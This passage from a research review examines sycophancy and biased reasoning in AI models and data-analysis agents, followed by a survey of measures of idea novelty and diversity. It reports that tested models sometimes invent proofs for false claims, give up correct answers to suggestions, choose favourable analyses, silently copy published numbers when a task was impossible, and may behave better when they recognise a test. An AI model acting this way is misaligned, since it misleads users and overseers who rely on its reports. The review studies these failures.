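The models that scored below 66.7% must sometimes have claimed a proof or proved a different statement without saying so. Even GPT-6 Astra identified the claim as false in only 77 of its 168 responses. In the other 91, it reported that it could not find a proof. Those reports were honest, but a user who believes the claim may conclude that the problem is just hard and keep believing it.

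Outside mathematics, the evidence comes largely from system cards, which are developers' reports of tests on their new models. Anthropic reports that sycophancy is "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but that excessively discouraging or dismissive responses are slightly more common. It also describes the later Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model at release on an automated audit, but that judgment covers many traits besides sycophancy. The alignment chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has headings for deception and for obeying restrictions, but none for sycophancy. Newer Claude models therefore appear to defer less than older ones, but comparisons between one developer's models do not show how often models across the industry defer.

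Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked signs of such recognition to a choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about how this recognition changes the model's behaviour. If models flatter users less when they detect a test, audits will underestimate sycophancy in ordinary use. The system card for Sonnet 5 reports only modest effects of this awareness on behaviour so far.

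### Giving up a correct answer

The false-theorem tests include the user's claim from the start, so they don't show whether a model would give up a correct answer. Testing that takes a question the model answers correctly on its own, which is then asked again with a wrong answer suggested by the user. *One Bias After Another* (2026) does this with reward models, adding "I think the answer is" followed by the suggestion. Skywork-Qwen-8B switched from the right answer to the suggested wrong one in 20–37% of cases, depending on the set of questions, and AllenAI-Llama-8B did so in 27–76%. Language models trained with reward models that switch in this way will learn to do the same.

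The researchers then tried to remove the bias by deleting the part of each reward model's internal representation that distinguished agreement from disagreement. This reduced switching in 17 of 20 combinations of model and question set. In one of the others, AllenAI-Llama-8B on mathematics questions, switching rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

If a test's suggestions are always wrong, a model can get a perfect score by ignoring users. That would be a poor policy for a research assistant, because its director may know things it does not. *One Bias After Another* therefore also counts how often a correct suggestion leads a reward model to the right choice when it would otherwise have chosen wrongly. Ideally, an assistant would resist wrong suggestions and accept correct ones, which requires it to judge how much weight to give the user's opinion.

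Bayes' rule gives a standard for this. Take a question with two possible answers. The model gives its own answer a probability p, and then a user who is right with probability a supports the other one. The odds that the model's answer is correct should become

p / (1 − p) × (1 − a) / a.

If the model is 80% confident and the user who disagrees is an expert who is right 90% of the time on such questions, the odds that the model's answer is correct fall from 4 to 0.44, a probability of 31%, so it should switch. If the user is right only 60% of the time, the probability falls to 73%, and the model should keep its answer but express less confidence. If the model has checked a disproof and is 99.9% sure that a theorem is false, the expert's disagreement lowers this only to 99.1%. The user's expertise therefore does not justify the false proofs in *BrokenMath*, at least where the model can find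 the error.

The formula assumes that the user's errors are independent of the model's. An expert's opinion provides less evidence than the formula implies if it comes from papers the model also learned from. Repeating an objection without a new argument adds no evidence, so a model that changes its answer on the third repetition is deferring. Asking a model to test a hypothesis is also weaker evidence for the hypothesis than saying it is true, since researchers often test ideas they doubt.

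Attributing the same opinion to a stranger instead of the user separates sycophancy from anchoring. If the stranger and the user are equally expert, it also separates sycophancy from rational updating, because the opinion is equally good evidence from either. Any further shift towards the opinion when it is the user's is then sycophancy, even on a question whose answer nobody knows.

### Searching only for support

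An assistant can also reinforce a hypothesis by choosing uninformative tests. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a version of Wason's number puzzle. The model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule. On each of 45 turns, it guesses the rule, proposes three numbers and learns whether they fit. Several rules fit the starting numbers, so the model has to test other numbers to tell the rules apart.

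Suppose the starting numbers are 79, 43 and 31, the hidden rule is that no number is larger than the one before it, and the model guesses that all three must be prime. If it proposes 11, 7 and 5, the answer is yes, but those numbers fit both rules. A yes to 10, 8 and 6, none of which is prime, would refute the guess.

The researchers tested eleven configurations, five without step-by-step reasoning and six with it, in 80 games each. Up to the first correct guess, or the end of the game if there was none, 58% to 88% of tests fitted the model's current guess, depending on the configuration. Success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Configurations that more often tested numbers that did not fit their own guess tended to find the rule more often. Wason saw the same pattern in people. Participants whose first announced rule was correct ran 1.79 disconfirming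 tests for every confirming one, compared with 0.24 for those whose first rule was wrong.

Reasoning improved success without making the search less one-sided. Qwen3-32B found the rule in 33% of games without reasoning and 41% with it, but the share of its tests that could contradict its guess in this way fell from a third to about an eighth. The model may have become better at interpreting results while still choosing poor tests.

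Confirming tests can be useful, because they sometimes refute a wrong guess. If the model guesses "all positive numbers" and the hidden rule is "all prime numbers", the test 4, 6, 8 fits the guess but gets a no, which shows the guess is wrong. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is most informative when the true rule is broader than the guess, as it generally was in their games. In research problems where it is not, a high share of confirming tests would be weaker evidence of bias.

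Two instructions that psychologists developed for people made the models search more widely. "Think in opposites" is an instruction to pick one property of the last test and propose numbers with the opposite property. "Dual goal" is an instruction to find two rules, one for the numbers that fit the hidden rule and another for the rest. The environment then labels each test with the name of one of the two rules instead of "yes" or "no", so a test that would have received a "no" becomes an example of the second rule. The table shows average success rates.

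| Instruction | Six configurations with reasoning | Five without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 42% | 19% |
| Think in opposites | 55% | 25% |
| Dual goal | 57% | 13% |

The gains were statistically significant for the configurations with reasoning. For the others, the first instruction helped slightly and the second hurt slightly, perhaps because keeping track of two rules was too demanding.

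Jhaveri and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models to search this way without the instruction. They recorded the tests a model proposed when told to think in opposites, then fine-tuned models to propose the same tests when given only the ordinary prompt. Training raised success to about the level achieved with the instruction. The benefit partly carried over to a puzzle about which objects switch on a machine, although giving the instruction worked better there. When allowed to retry after wrong answers, the trained 8-billion-parameter model solved 60% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 33% for the original. The gains for a larger model were small and could be due to chance.

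In all these games, the model tested its own guess. A director who supplies the hypothesis might make the search even more one-sided, but the experiment did not test this.

In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) gave nine models logic problems about things with made-up names, so that the models couldn't rely on memorized facts, and revealed new information one fact at a time. On problems about general rules with exceptions, nearly all the models handled facts that supported their current conclusion more accurately than facts that overturned it. Several correctly reported that a new fact weakened the conclusion but failed to change it. A research agent with this fault could run a good test, record the contrary result accurately in its notes, and still write up the original hypothesis as confirmed.

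### From known answers to open questions

When the answer to a question is known, an experimenter can show that a suggestion caused an error. This isn't possible with open research questions, and it is unclear whether models defer more on them. Most of the models tested in *BrokenMath* deferred more often on problems they could not solve, and the theory of Shapira and colleagues predicts the largest shifts where a model starts out undecided. But some of BrokenArXiv's claims had been open conjectures until recently, and GPT-6 Astra admitted failure instead of inventing proofs. Models may find it easier to resist suggestions in mathematics, because a missing step in a proof gives them a definite reason to stop. A weak argument in another field, such as one that a questionnaire measures honesty, may have no gap that obvious.

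The tests also state the mistaken claim explicitly, whereas a director's framing is often implicit. For example, a request to compare two models on an honesty questionnaire contains no false claim for the assistant to reject.

Researchers can study such cases with anchoring experiments, which don't require a correct answer. They can give opposite suggestions to different runs and compare the conclusions, as they have done with agents that analyse whole datasets. Some of the difference between the conclusions may be reasonable, though, if the suggestion comes from someone who knows the subject.

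## Experiments in which AI agents analyse data after being told what to believe

An agent that analyses a dataset has more room to favour a hypothesis than a model that answers a single question, because it must make many choices that the data do not settle. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. The International Social Survey Programme has asked people in dozens of countries whether their government should provide jobs, health care, housing and other help. The researcher can analyse any of six such questions or combine them into a scale. They can measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad (the stock) or the rate at which people arrive (the flow), and a country with a large, long-settled immigrant population may have few new arrivals. They can compare countries with one another, which risks confusing the effects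 of immigration with those of other national differences, or compare each country with itself over time, which leaves much less variation to learn from.

Seven outcomes, two measures of immigration, three sets of countries, three sets of survey years, four sets of control variables and three statistical models already make 1,512 possible analyses. A competent researcher could defend many of them, though some would be foolish. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this a "garden of forking paths", in which researchers can make a series of reasonable choices without noticing that they would have chosen differently if the data had been different.

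When 73 teams of researchers used the same data to test whether immigration lowers support for welfare, their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, as Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*. George Borjas and Nate Breznau later found that teams opposed to immigration tended to conclude that it lowers support for welfare, while teams in favour of it tended to conclude the opposite.

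### Opposed beliefs over ten rounds

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether AI agents would split in the same way. They gave agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 a short description of a scientist to act as. One scientist wanted tougher immigration laws and thought that immigration undermines support for redistribution. The other wanted looser laws and thought that immigration might even strengthen that support. Both descriptions encouraged the agent to trust its own judgment about which findings were credible and ended with a request to analyse the data rigorously, without asking for a particular result.

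Each agent worked in ten rounds, and each round began with an instruction to recall its perspective. The agent then fitted ten statistical models and looked at the results before planning the next ten. At the end it chose one of its 100 models as its main finding. The researchers ran 20 agents with each belief on this question and three others, about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight, producing 160 reports.

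The two groups of agents reached opposing conclusions about immigration. They estimated how much support for welfare changes with each extra percentage point of immigrants, and the groups' average estimates differed by 2.0 percentage points. The gap between human teams with opposing views was 2.8 points, so the agents reproduced 72% of it. Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which breaks any real link with attitudes to welfare. The two groups' estimates still differed by 0.8 points, so the agents' choices alone were enough to produce a disagreement.

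The groups disagreed much more about statistical significance. A Z statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, which measures sampling uncertainty, and by convention a value beyond about ±2 is significant. An estimate of 0.010 has a Z of 1 if its standard error is 0.010, and a Z of 5 if its standard error is 0.002. The agents' average Z statistics were 5.7 apart, compared with 0.6 for the human teams. The agents therefore disagreed less than people about the size of the effect but with far more apparent certainty, so whether they amplified the human split depends on the measure. Part of this contrast may come from the reporting rule, because every agent had to single out one model from 100, while the human teams submitted 21 analyses each on average.

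Reviewers passed most of the reports. An agent running on GPT-5.4 passed 86% of them, after another agent had repaired faults in how they calculated uncertainty. The gaps above include only reports that passed this review. Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics also rated each of 40 reports, and at least two of the three passed 78% of them. But the reviewers saw only a summary of the chosen analysis, without the 99 alternatives, so they could not have noticed selective reporting. The AI reviewer also predicted the human reviewers' rejections poorly. It agreed with their majority on 28 of the 40 reports, fewer than the 31 it would have matched by passing every report.

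Because the agents logged every model, the researchers could trace where the gap came from. In the first round, when the agents had no earlier results to react to, the two groups produced nearly identical estimates. The gap then widened as each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next. Miao and colleagues call the growth between the first and tenth rounds "exploration", and the further increase from the average tenth-round model to the reported one "selection". As an invented example, if the groups are level in round 1, 1.2 points apart in round 10 and 2.0 points apart in their final reports, exploration contributes 1.2 points and selection 0.8. In the experiment, exploration and selection both contributed substantially on all four questions.

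Simple regressions gave two agents with opposite beliefs similar small negative estimates. In its notes, the anti-immigration agent recorded them as evidence that immigration lowers support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent wrote that differences between countries probably distorted them, and planned to look at changes within each country instead. That objection is sensible and a reviewer would accept it, but it reflects bias because only the agent with an unwelcome result raised it. The odds of using a measure based on the flow of immigrants were also 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration ones, and models based on flow gave positive estimates far more often than models based on the stock of immigrants.

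### The m-value

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. It treats the analysis as fixed and imagines new samples of data, so it takes no account of how the researchers came to choose that analysis. Miao and colleagues propose a companion measure, the m-value (short for multiverse value), which keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis. For a reported result t, it is

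m = 2 × the smaller of Pr(T ≤ t) and Pr(T ≥ t),

where T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from a set of defensible ones. To build such a set for the immigration question, the researchers ran agents with a pro-immigration belief, an anti-immigration belief and no stated belief. They pooled all the models the agents had tried and kept the 4,392 that passed review, at a total cost of about $100. If 110 of these give a Z statistic at least as low as a published one, the published result has an m-value of 2 × 110 / 4,392, or about 0.05.

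The middle 95% of the set had Z statistics from −5.3 to 2.9, so defensible analyses of the same data can give a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. The human teams' results fell at the extremes more often than random draws from the set would. About 5% of random draws would have an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% of the human results did. The share was 40% among statistically significant human results, compared with 16.7% among the agents' significant results.

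Miao and colleagues see this as consistent with substantial selective reporting. It could also mean that people use methods that agents seldom try. About a fifth of the human analyses used types of statistical model that none of the agents' analyses used. Alizadeh and colleagues had agents work on the same question and compared the agents' models with 342 human ones on 174 possible choices. No agent model matched a human one on all 174.

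A low m-value shows that a result is unusual among the analyses agents produce, but the result may still be correct. If most of those analyses share a mistake, the correct one will look extreme. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the set of analyses with GPT-5.4, the human results kept nearly the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.93. The measure therefore does not depend on one model, but two models that learned from the same textbooks may make the same mistakes. The m-value is also calculated for a given question and dataset, so it can reveal a selective choice of analysis but not a poor framing.

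### Choosing an analysis and stating a verdict

Alizadeh and colleagues found much less evidence that a stated belief matters. They used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5. Each agent had to write a research plan before running any analysis, follow it exactly, and then declare the hypothesis supported, unsupported or not testable. The rules forbade tuning the results. The researchers ran each agent 20 times with no stated belief and 20 times with an opening sentence that cast it as a social scientist who is convinced that immigration erodes support for social policy and wants tougher immigration laws.

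Averaged over all the models in a run, the estimates barely changed for either agent, moving from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. Among the human teams, those opposed to immigration averaged −0.013 and neutral teams averaged −0.001. Verdicts of support rose from 2 to 5 of 20 runs for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 of 20 for Codex. Both increases could easily be due to chance, but with so few runs, the Claude Code figures are also compatible with a true rise of more than 30 percentage points.

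The belief seemed to change the agents' methods more than their results, but the evidence that it changed their methods is weak. Claude Code included more countries, for example, and Codex more often controlled for stable differences between countries and between years. None of these individual shifts was statistically detectable.

In a third condition, the researchers asked the agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code declared support in 18 of 20 runs (90%), compared with 10% before, but the share of its models that showed a significant negative effect rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Codex's verdicts changed little, with 5 declaring support instead of 3.

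Alizadeh and colleagues use this result to distinguish the design of an analysis from its verdict. The design consists of the measures, samples and statistical models that produce the estimates. The verdict comes from applying a rule to those estimates, such as declaring support if at least four of six outcomes show a significant negative effect. An audit of only Claude Code's coefficients would have found that the request for supporting results had almost no effect. Estimates and conclusions were also loosely related among the human teams in the original study, where the share of a team's results that favoured the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

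The researchers attribute Claude Code's reversal mainly to missing rules. Only 8 of its plans stated a rule for reaching a verdict, down from 11, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule declared support. But the researchers' own counts imply that having a rule did little to prevent the reversal. In the default condition, none of the 11 runs with a rule declared support. After the request, 18 runs did, and at most 12 of those lacked a rule, so at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule must have declared support. Some of the new rules were probably easier to satisfy, and in three runs the agent visibly relaxed its criterion. This suggests that a person who wants a reliable verdict should write the rule, or at least check that the agent applied it.

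Claude Code's verdicts may also reflect instruction-following more than bias. It was told to pick favourable results, and a verdict of support fairly describes the results it picked. The verdict misleads only readers who don't know about that instruction.

Seeing the expected answer can distort an agent's report even when the agent doesn't choose the analysis. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) had agents rerun the original code of 54 papers. Ten of the 221 tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and the agents always reported this when they had only the replication files. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code reported it only 63.3% of the time, and Codex 90%. In the other cases, they tended to copy the published number.

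### Why the two immigration experiments disagree

The two immigration experiments used the same survey data, but they differed in almost everything else that could affect the result.

| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-5.4 as a check | Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 |
| Beliefs compared | Pro-immigration and anti-immigration | Anti-immigration and none stated |
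| How often the prompt invokes the belief | At the start and in each of ten rounds | Once, at the start |
| Planning | Ten rounds, each planned after seeing earlier results | One plan, written before any results |
| What the researchers compared | One model chosen from 100 | The average of all models, and the verdict |

The planning rule looks like the best explanation. Miao's two groups hardly differed in round 1, and an agent that must settle its plan before seeing any results never gets much further than that round. If so, the findings are compatible, and a stated belief has little influence on the analyses an agent thinks of first but more on how it reacts to their results. The reporting rule would widen the difference, because an average over all models doesn't show whether an agent picked out the one with the most welcome result. But this rule can't explain the whole conflict, because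 Miao and colleagues found a gap between the groups' averages in the later rounds, before any model was selected.

Which side the researchers tested may also matter. In Miao and colleagues' set of defensible analyses, 71% of the estimates were negative, so an agent that expected a negative effect could often find one without searching. Pro-immigration agents had to search more for a result that fit their view. Alizadeh and colleagues did not include any pro-immigration agents, and they told every agent that an earlier study had found no general effect, which may have anchored all their estimates near zero. Miao and colleagues saw a similar gap with GPT-5.4, so it is not unique to Claude, but more recent models may be less easily swayed.

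A larger experiment complicates the explanation based on planning. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, collected 4,946 runs from four models on three questions. One was whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, on which 20 of 29 human teams had found significant evidence of bias. Each agent reported one main estimate. Although the agents could revise their analyses after seeing results, prompts that presented the hypothesis as plausible or implausible changed their verdicts only modestly. Prompts that asked the agents to seek confirmation had a much larger effect. The share of runs that declared support differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical prompt and the strongest confirmation-seeking prompt, depending on the question.

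Miao and colleagues report a similar pattern from a working paper by Asher and colleagues, *Do Claude Code and Codex p-Hack?* (2026). P-hacking means trying analyses until one gives a significant result. A hint about the desired direction shifted the agents' estimates only modestly, but explicit prompting could make the agents inflate them.

The freedom to react to results may therefore not be enough to produce a large gap. Unlike Bertran's agents, Miao's had to fit 100 models and received a reminder of their belief before each new batch. These reminders could explain why the gap in Miao's experiment kept growing. Bertran's agents also had to estimate a prescribed quantity, but this is less likely to explain the difference between the experiments, because Miao's groups still differed when the researchers prescribed one.

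To separate these explanations, an experimenter could give one model the immigration data and have it run ten batches of analyses under every combination of three conditions:

- the belief is pro-immigration, anti-immigration or absent;
- the agent plans all ten batches in advance, or revises its plan after each one;
- the prompt states the belief once, or repeats it before every batch.

Running each of the 12 combinations 20 times would take 240 runs and cost about $400 at the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid. If the gap comes from reacting to results, it should appear only when the agent can revise its plan. If it comes from the reminders, it should also appear in plans written in advance. The experimenter could use the logs to compare the average result of all the models with the result of the one the agent reports, and the agent's own verdict with one from a rule fixed beforehand.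 Repeating the experiment with a newer AI model would show whether the effect is fading.

In all these experiments, a prompt stands in for the director. Real directors may mention what they believe only once, which would probably have a modest effect. But they may also keep sending analyses back until they see a result they like, which is closer to asking for confirmation.

Reading the full record of a run makes such steering easier to catch. Bertran and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit full transcripts, including the code and intermediate results. It rejected 53–57% of the runs in which the agent sought confirmation and 21–23% of the others. Discarding the rejected runs narrowed the differences in results between prompts but did not remove them.

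### The agents' own beliefs

Agents can also favour beliefs that nobody gave them. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) first measured what four agents believed by repeatedly asking them which of two propositions was more likely. All four thought alcohol was a more likely cause of throat cancer than COVID-19 vaccination was. Yang then gave them synthetic medical records in which only the name of the exposure varied: alcohol, vaccination or "exposure X". Similar tests covered election fraud and military forecasts. The main experiment had 1,800 runs.

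In all three fields, the agents tended to reach a positive conclusion most often when the label matched their beliefs. In every run about alcohol, GLM-5.2 concluded that the exposure caused cancer, but it did so in only 12% of runs about vaccination, although the numbers were identical. This can be rational, because a person with good reason to think vaccines are harmless should demand stronger evidence of harm. But it may still mislead a user who wants to know what one dataset shows, because the agent does not disclose how much of its conclusion comes from its prior belief.

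To test for less defensible behaviour, Yang used a common statistical mistake. The mistake was to control for doctor visits and medication use after the exposure, which can distort the estimate because the exposure may have affected them. In one version of the data the exposure was harmful and the mistake hid some or all of the harm, while in the other the exposure was harmless and the mistake made it look dangerous. An agent that controls for later visits because of something it knows about vaccines should do so in both versions. The table shows how often each agent's preferred analysis contained the mistake.

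| Agent | Harmful, labelled alcohol | Harmful, labelled vaccine | Harmless, labelled alcohol | Harmless, labelled vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash made the mistake more often for vaccines when it hid harm, and more often for alcohol when it created the appearance of harm. Claude Opus 4.8 made it mostly where it made a harmful vaccine look safer. It also searched longer there, running an average of 4.5 more commands after fitting the correct model for vaccination, compared with 1.1 for alcohol. Checking a surprising result more thoroughly is good practice, so the longer search is weaker evidence of bias than choosing a worse analysis at the end. Yang calls the evidence for motivated reasoning suggestive.

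Clearer instructions narrowed the gap between alcohol and vaccination in the harmful version. The gap fell from 88 to 72 percentage points when Yang told GLM-5.2 exactly which effect to estimate, and to 54 when Yang marked the later visits and medication as post-exposure measures.

An agent with such beliefs would resist a director who suspected a vaccine, whether or not the suspicion was correct. A director who shared its beliefs might mistake its agreement for independent confirmation. Using several models would not necessarily help, because all four agents ranked the medical propositions in the same order.

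Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, had fourteen models analyse simulated data on hospital mergers with a known correct answer, and added cues about which conclusion would be welcome. The models that were most often right under neutral instructions were often the most easily swayed. Part of this trade-off may arise because a model that is rarely right has few correct conclusions to abandon. Results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that the trade-off is avoidable. The label changed its conclusions about election fraud, but its yes-or-no answers in the medical and military tasks stayed much the same, and Yang found that it often applied a fixed analytical rule regardless of the intermediate results.

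## How novelty and diversity of ideas are measured, and how valid the measures are

In the data-analysis experiments, the researchers had already chosen the question, but an assistant can also influence the earlier choice of what to study and how. To tell whether assistants narrow or widen that choice, researchers need to measure both novelty, which is how far an idea differs from existing work, and diversity, which is how far the ideas in a set differ from one another. Ideas can have either property without the other. For example, if nine agents all propose the same unprecedented experiment, their ideas are novel but not diverse.

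### Distances between texts

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. When every vector z has length 1, the product z_i · z_j is the cosine similarity of two texts, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) defines the diversity of N ideas as the average cosine distance over all pairs:

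D = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ_{i<j} (1 − z_i · z_j).

The average distance between pairs of ideas, D, can be the same whether or not the ideas are clustered. If ten ideas form two groups of five, with identical ideas within each group and a distance of 0.9 between the groups, D is 0.5. D is also 0.5 for ten different ideas that all lie 0.5 apart. The average distance from each idea to its nearest neighbour differs, at 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The Vendi Score, which converts the similarities into an effective number of distinct ideas, also differs, at about 2.0 and 5.3. To measure novelty, researchers can use the distance from an idea to the nearest earlier paper.

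Embedding similarity also depends on wording. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, collected ideas for fitness products from people and from GPT-4o. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37 because they used different words. The model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71 because it described both in terms of sensors, tracking and companion apps. The researchers then classified every idea by fitness context, psychological need and product form. People's ideas were more diverse than the model's by both measures, but the standardized gap was two to three times as large with embeddings as with categories.

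*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) used embeddings to compare human and AI ideas in five datasets. The AI ideas were less diverse in all five, by 0.38 to 5.5 standard deviations. Some of the larger gaps may reflect uniform writing as well as uniform ideas.

A simpler measure is the share of ideas that do not duplicate another idea in the set. Researchers often count two ideas as duplicates when their embeddings are closer than some threshold, so this measure has the same problem with wording. It also falls as a model generates more ideas. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) used an idea generator from an earlier study by Chenglei Si and colleagues. The generator produced about 200 distinct ideas per topic out of 4,000 (5%), but 138 out of 500 (28%). Comparisons between models therefore need the same number of ideas from each.

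### Categories

Shannon entropy measures how evenly ideas are spread over categories. If a share p_k of the ideas falls in category k, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ_k p_k log2 p_k.

Wen and colleagues used it to follow nine agents that were looking for ways to train a strong model with a weaker model's supervision. Claude sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families, such as self-training, distillation and data filtering. If nine agents work on nine different methods, each share is 1/9 and the entropy is log2 9 = 3.17 bits. If seven work on one method and two on another, it is

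−(7/9) log2(7/9) − (2/9) log2(2/9) = 0.28 + 0.48 = 0.76 bits.

Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of methods, which is 9 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

The answer depends on where the researcher draws the boundaries between categories. Suppose the seven agents all use self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions, but each uses a different rule to decide which predictions to trust. The table shows three ways to classify the same nine projects.

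| Classification | Projects per category | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Merge both methods into one broad family | 9 | 0 bits |
| Keep the two methods | 7, 2 | 0.76 bits |
| Split self-training into seven variants | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 2.95 bits |

Splitting a category can raise the entropy but never lower it. Some researchers divide the entropy by its maximum, log2 of the number of categories, to get a normalized value between 0 and 1, but this value still depends on the number of categories. The seven-and-two split has a normalized entropy of 0.76 in a scheme with two categories, but 0.22 in one with eleven categories, nine of them empty.

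Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) built a taxonomy of research ideas in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*. They began with eleven kinds of research opportunity and nine kinds of method, tried them on 150 papers, merged near-duplicates, split labels that mixed opportunity with method, and ended with seven of each. A model then labelled the ideas. Two of the researchers checked its labels on the same 150 papers, with an average agreement (Cohen's kappa) of 0.84 for opportunities and 0.81 for methods, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that the model applied the categories much as the researchers would, though the check did not test whether seven is the right number.

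Entropy also ignores which categories are popular. Suppose scientists devote 50% of their ideas to explanation, 30% to measurement and 20% to combining existing methods, while a model devotes 20%, 30% and 50% to the same categories. The two entropies are equal. Total variation distance picks up the difference:

TVD = ½ × Σ_c |P(c) − Q(c)|,

where P(c) and Q(c) are the shares of category c in the two sets. Here it is ½ × (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.3, meaning that 30% of the model's ideas would have to change category to match the scientists' distribution. If a researcher merged explanation with combination, the distance would fall to zero. Chen and colleagues also report the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. Neither measure shows whether the ideas within a category repeat one another, or which of the two distributions is better for science.

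These numbers measure diversity of framing only if the categories describe framings. Wen's nine agents could have reached 3.17 bits while all accepting the same score as the definition of success. Chen's opportunity categories come closer to describing framings, because they record the reason a study seems worth doing, such as a contradiction, a missing explanation or a lack of evidence.

### Citations and ratings

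Two ideas that cite the same papers probably build on the same work. If A and B are their reference lists, the overlap is the number of papers in both lists divided by the number in either:

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

One way to measure how similar two research proposals are is to divide the number of papers they both cite by the number of different papers cited in total. Two lists of 20 papers with five in common have an overlap of 5/35, or 14%. This overlap is a poor guide to how similar language models' ideas are. When Gupta and Pruthi asked models to add citations to their proposals, the models typically named a few well-known papers, so unrelated proposals may share references and a copied proposal may leave out its source.

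Other citation measures treat a paper as novel if it combines references that rarely appear together. *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?* (Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues, 2019) compared such scores with experts' assessments, and noted that earlier results had cast doubt on using cited references to measure novelty at all. *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026) instead measures the distance between the pieces of knowledge a paper combines. In one version of this measure, papers that experts had labelled as containing an interesting hypothesis scored 0.163 on average, compared with 0.143 for other papers. Papers labelled as new findings or technical advances did not score clearly higher than the rest. The measure may therefore capture novelty of hypotheses better than novelty of results.

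Researchers can also ask experts to rate each idea, often from 1 to 10. In principle, experts can recognise an old method under a new name. But they rate each idea separately, so a set of highly rated ideas may contain the same idea many times.

### Agreement with experts and between them

Experts often disagree about novelty. Si's team collected at least two expert ratings for each of 98 research ideas. According to *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026), pairs of experts gave the same idea the same novelty score 19.6% of the time and came within one point 49.1% of the time. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) split each idea's ratings at random into two halves and found a correlation of only 0.26 between the halves.

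Disagreement among the experts limits how closely any measure can match their ratings. If their errors are independent, the standard correction for averaging implies that even a perfect measure would correlate at about 0.64 with the experts' average. The automatic measure in *Navigating Ideation Space* reached 0.38, which is about as high as the agreement between pairs of experts but well below 0.64.

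The result extends beyond those 98 ideas. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), 105 experts compared pairs of AI-generated ideas, and two experts who saw the same pair agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time. Coin flips would agree 50% of the time if there were no ties. The study's Krippendorff's alpha, a second measure of agreement, was about 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance, which suggests much better agreement. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) notes that reviewers of grant proposals also agree only modestly, whatever the field or country.

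Experts agree more about novelty when they look at the same earlier work. In *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025), two of the researchers classified 51 ideas as novel, moderately novel or not novel after reading the most relevant papers, and reached a kappa of 0.64. In four of the eight disagreements they examined, one of them had overlooked a detail in a paper. Some disagreement about novelty is therefore about what already exists, and better searches could reduce it.

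A measure can also agree with experts for the wrong reason. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) tested automatic systems on papers that reviewers for a machine-learning conference had unanimously rated very high or very low on novelty. Only one system matched the ratings well, with a correlation of 0.69 for technical novelty. But the conference had accepted nearly all the papers rated high and rejected nearly all those rated low, and among accepted papers alone, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero. The overall correlation also hardly changed when Liu and Zhai gave the system the earlier literature for a random other paper. The system was apparently scoring how good a paper sounded. The same problem could affect RAND's *Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge*, which judged automatic measures by how closely they matched novelty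 scores from more than 40,000 expert raters.

### Searching for earlier work

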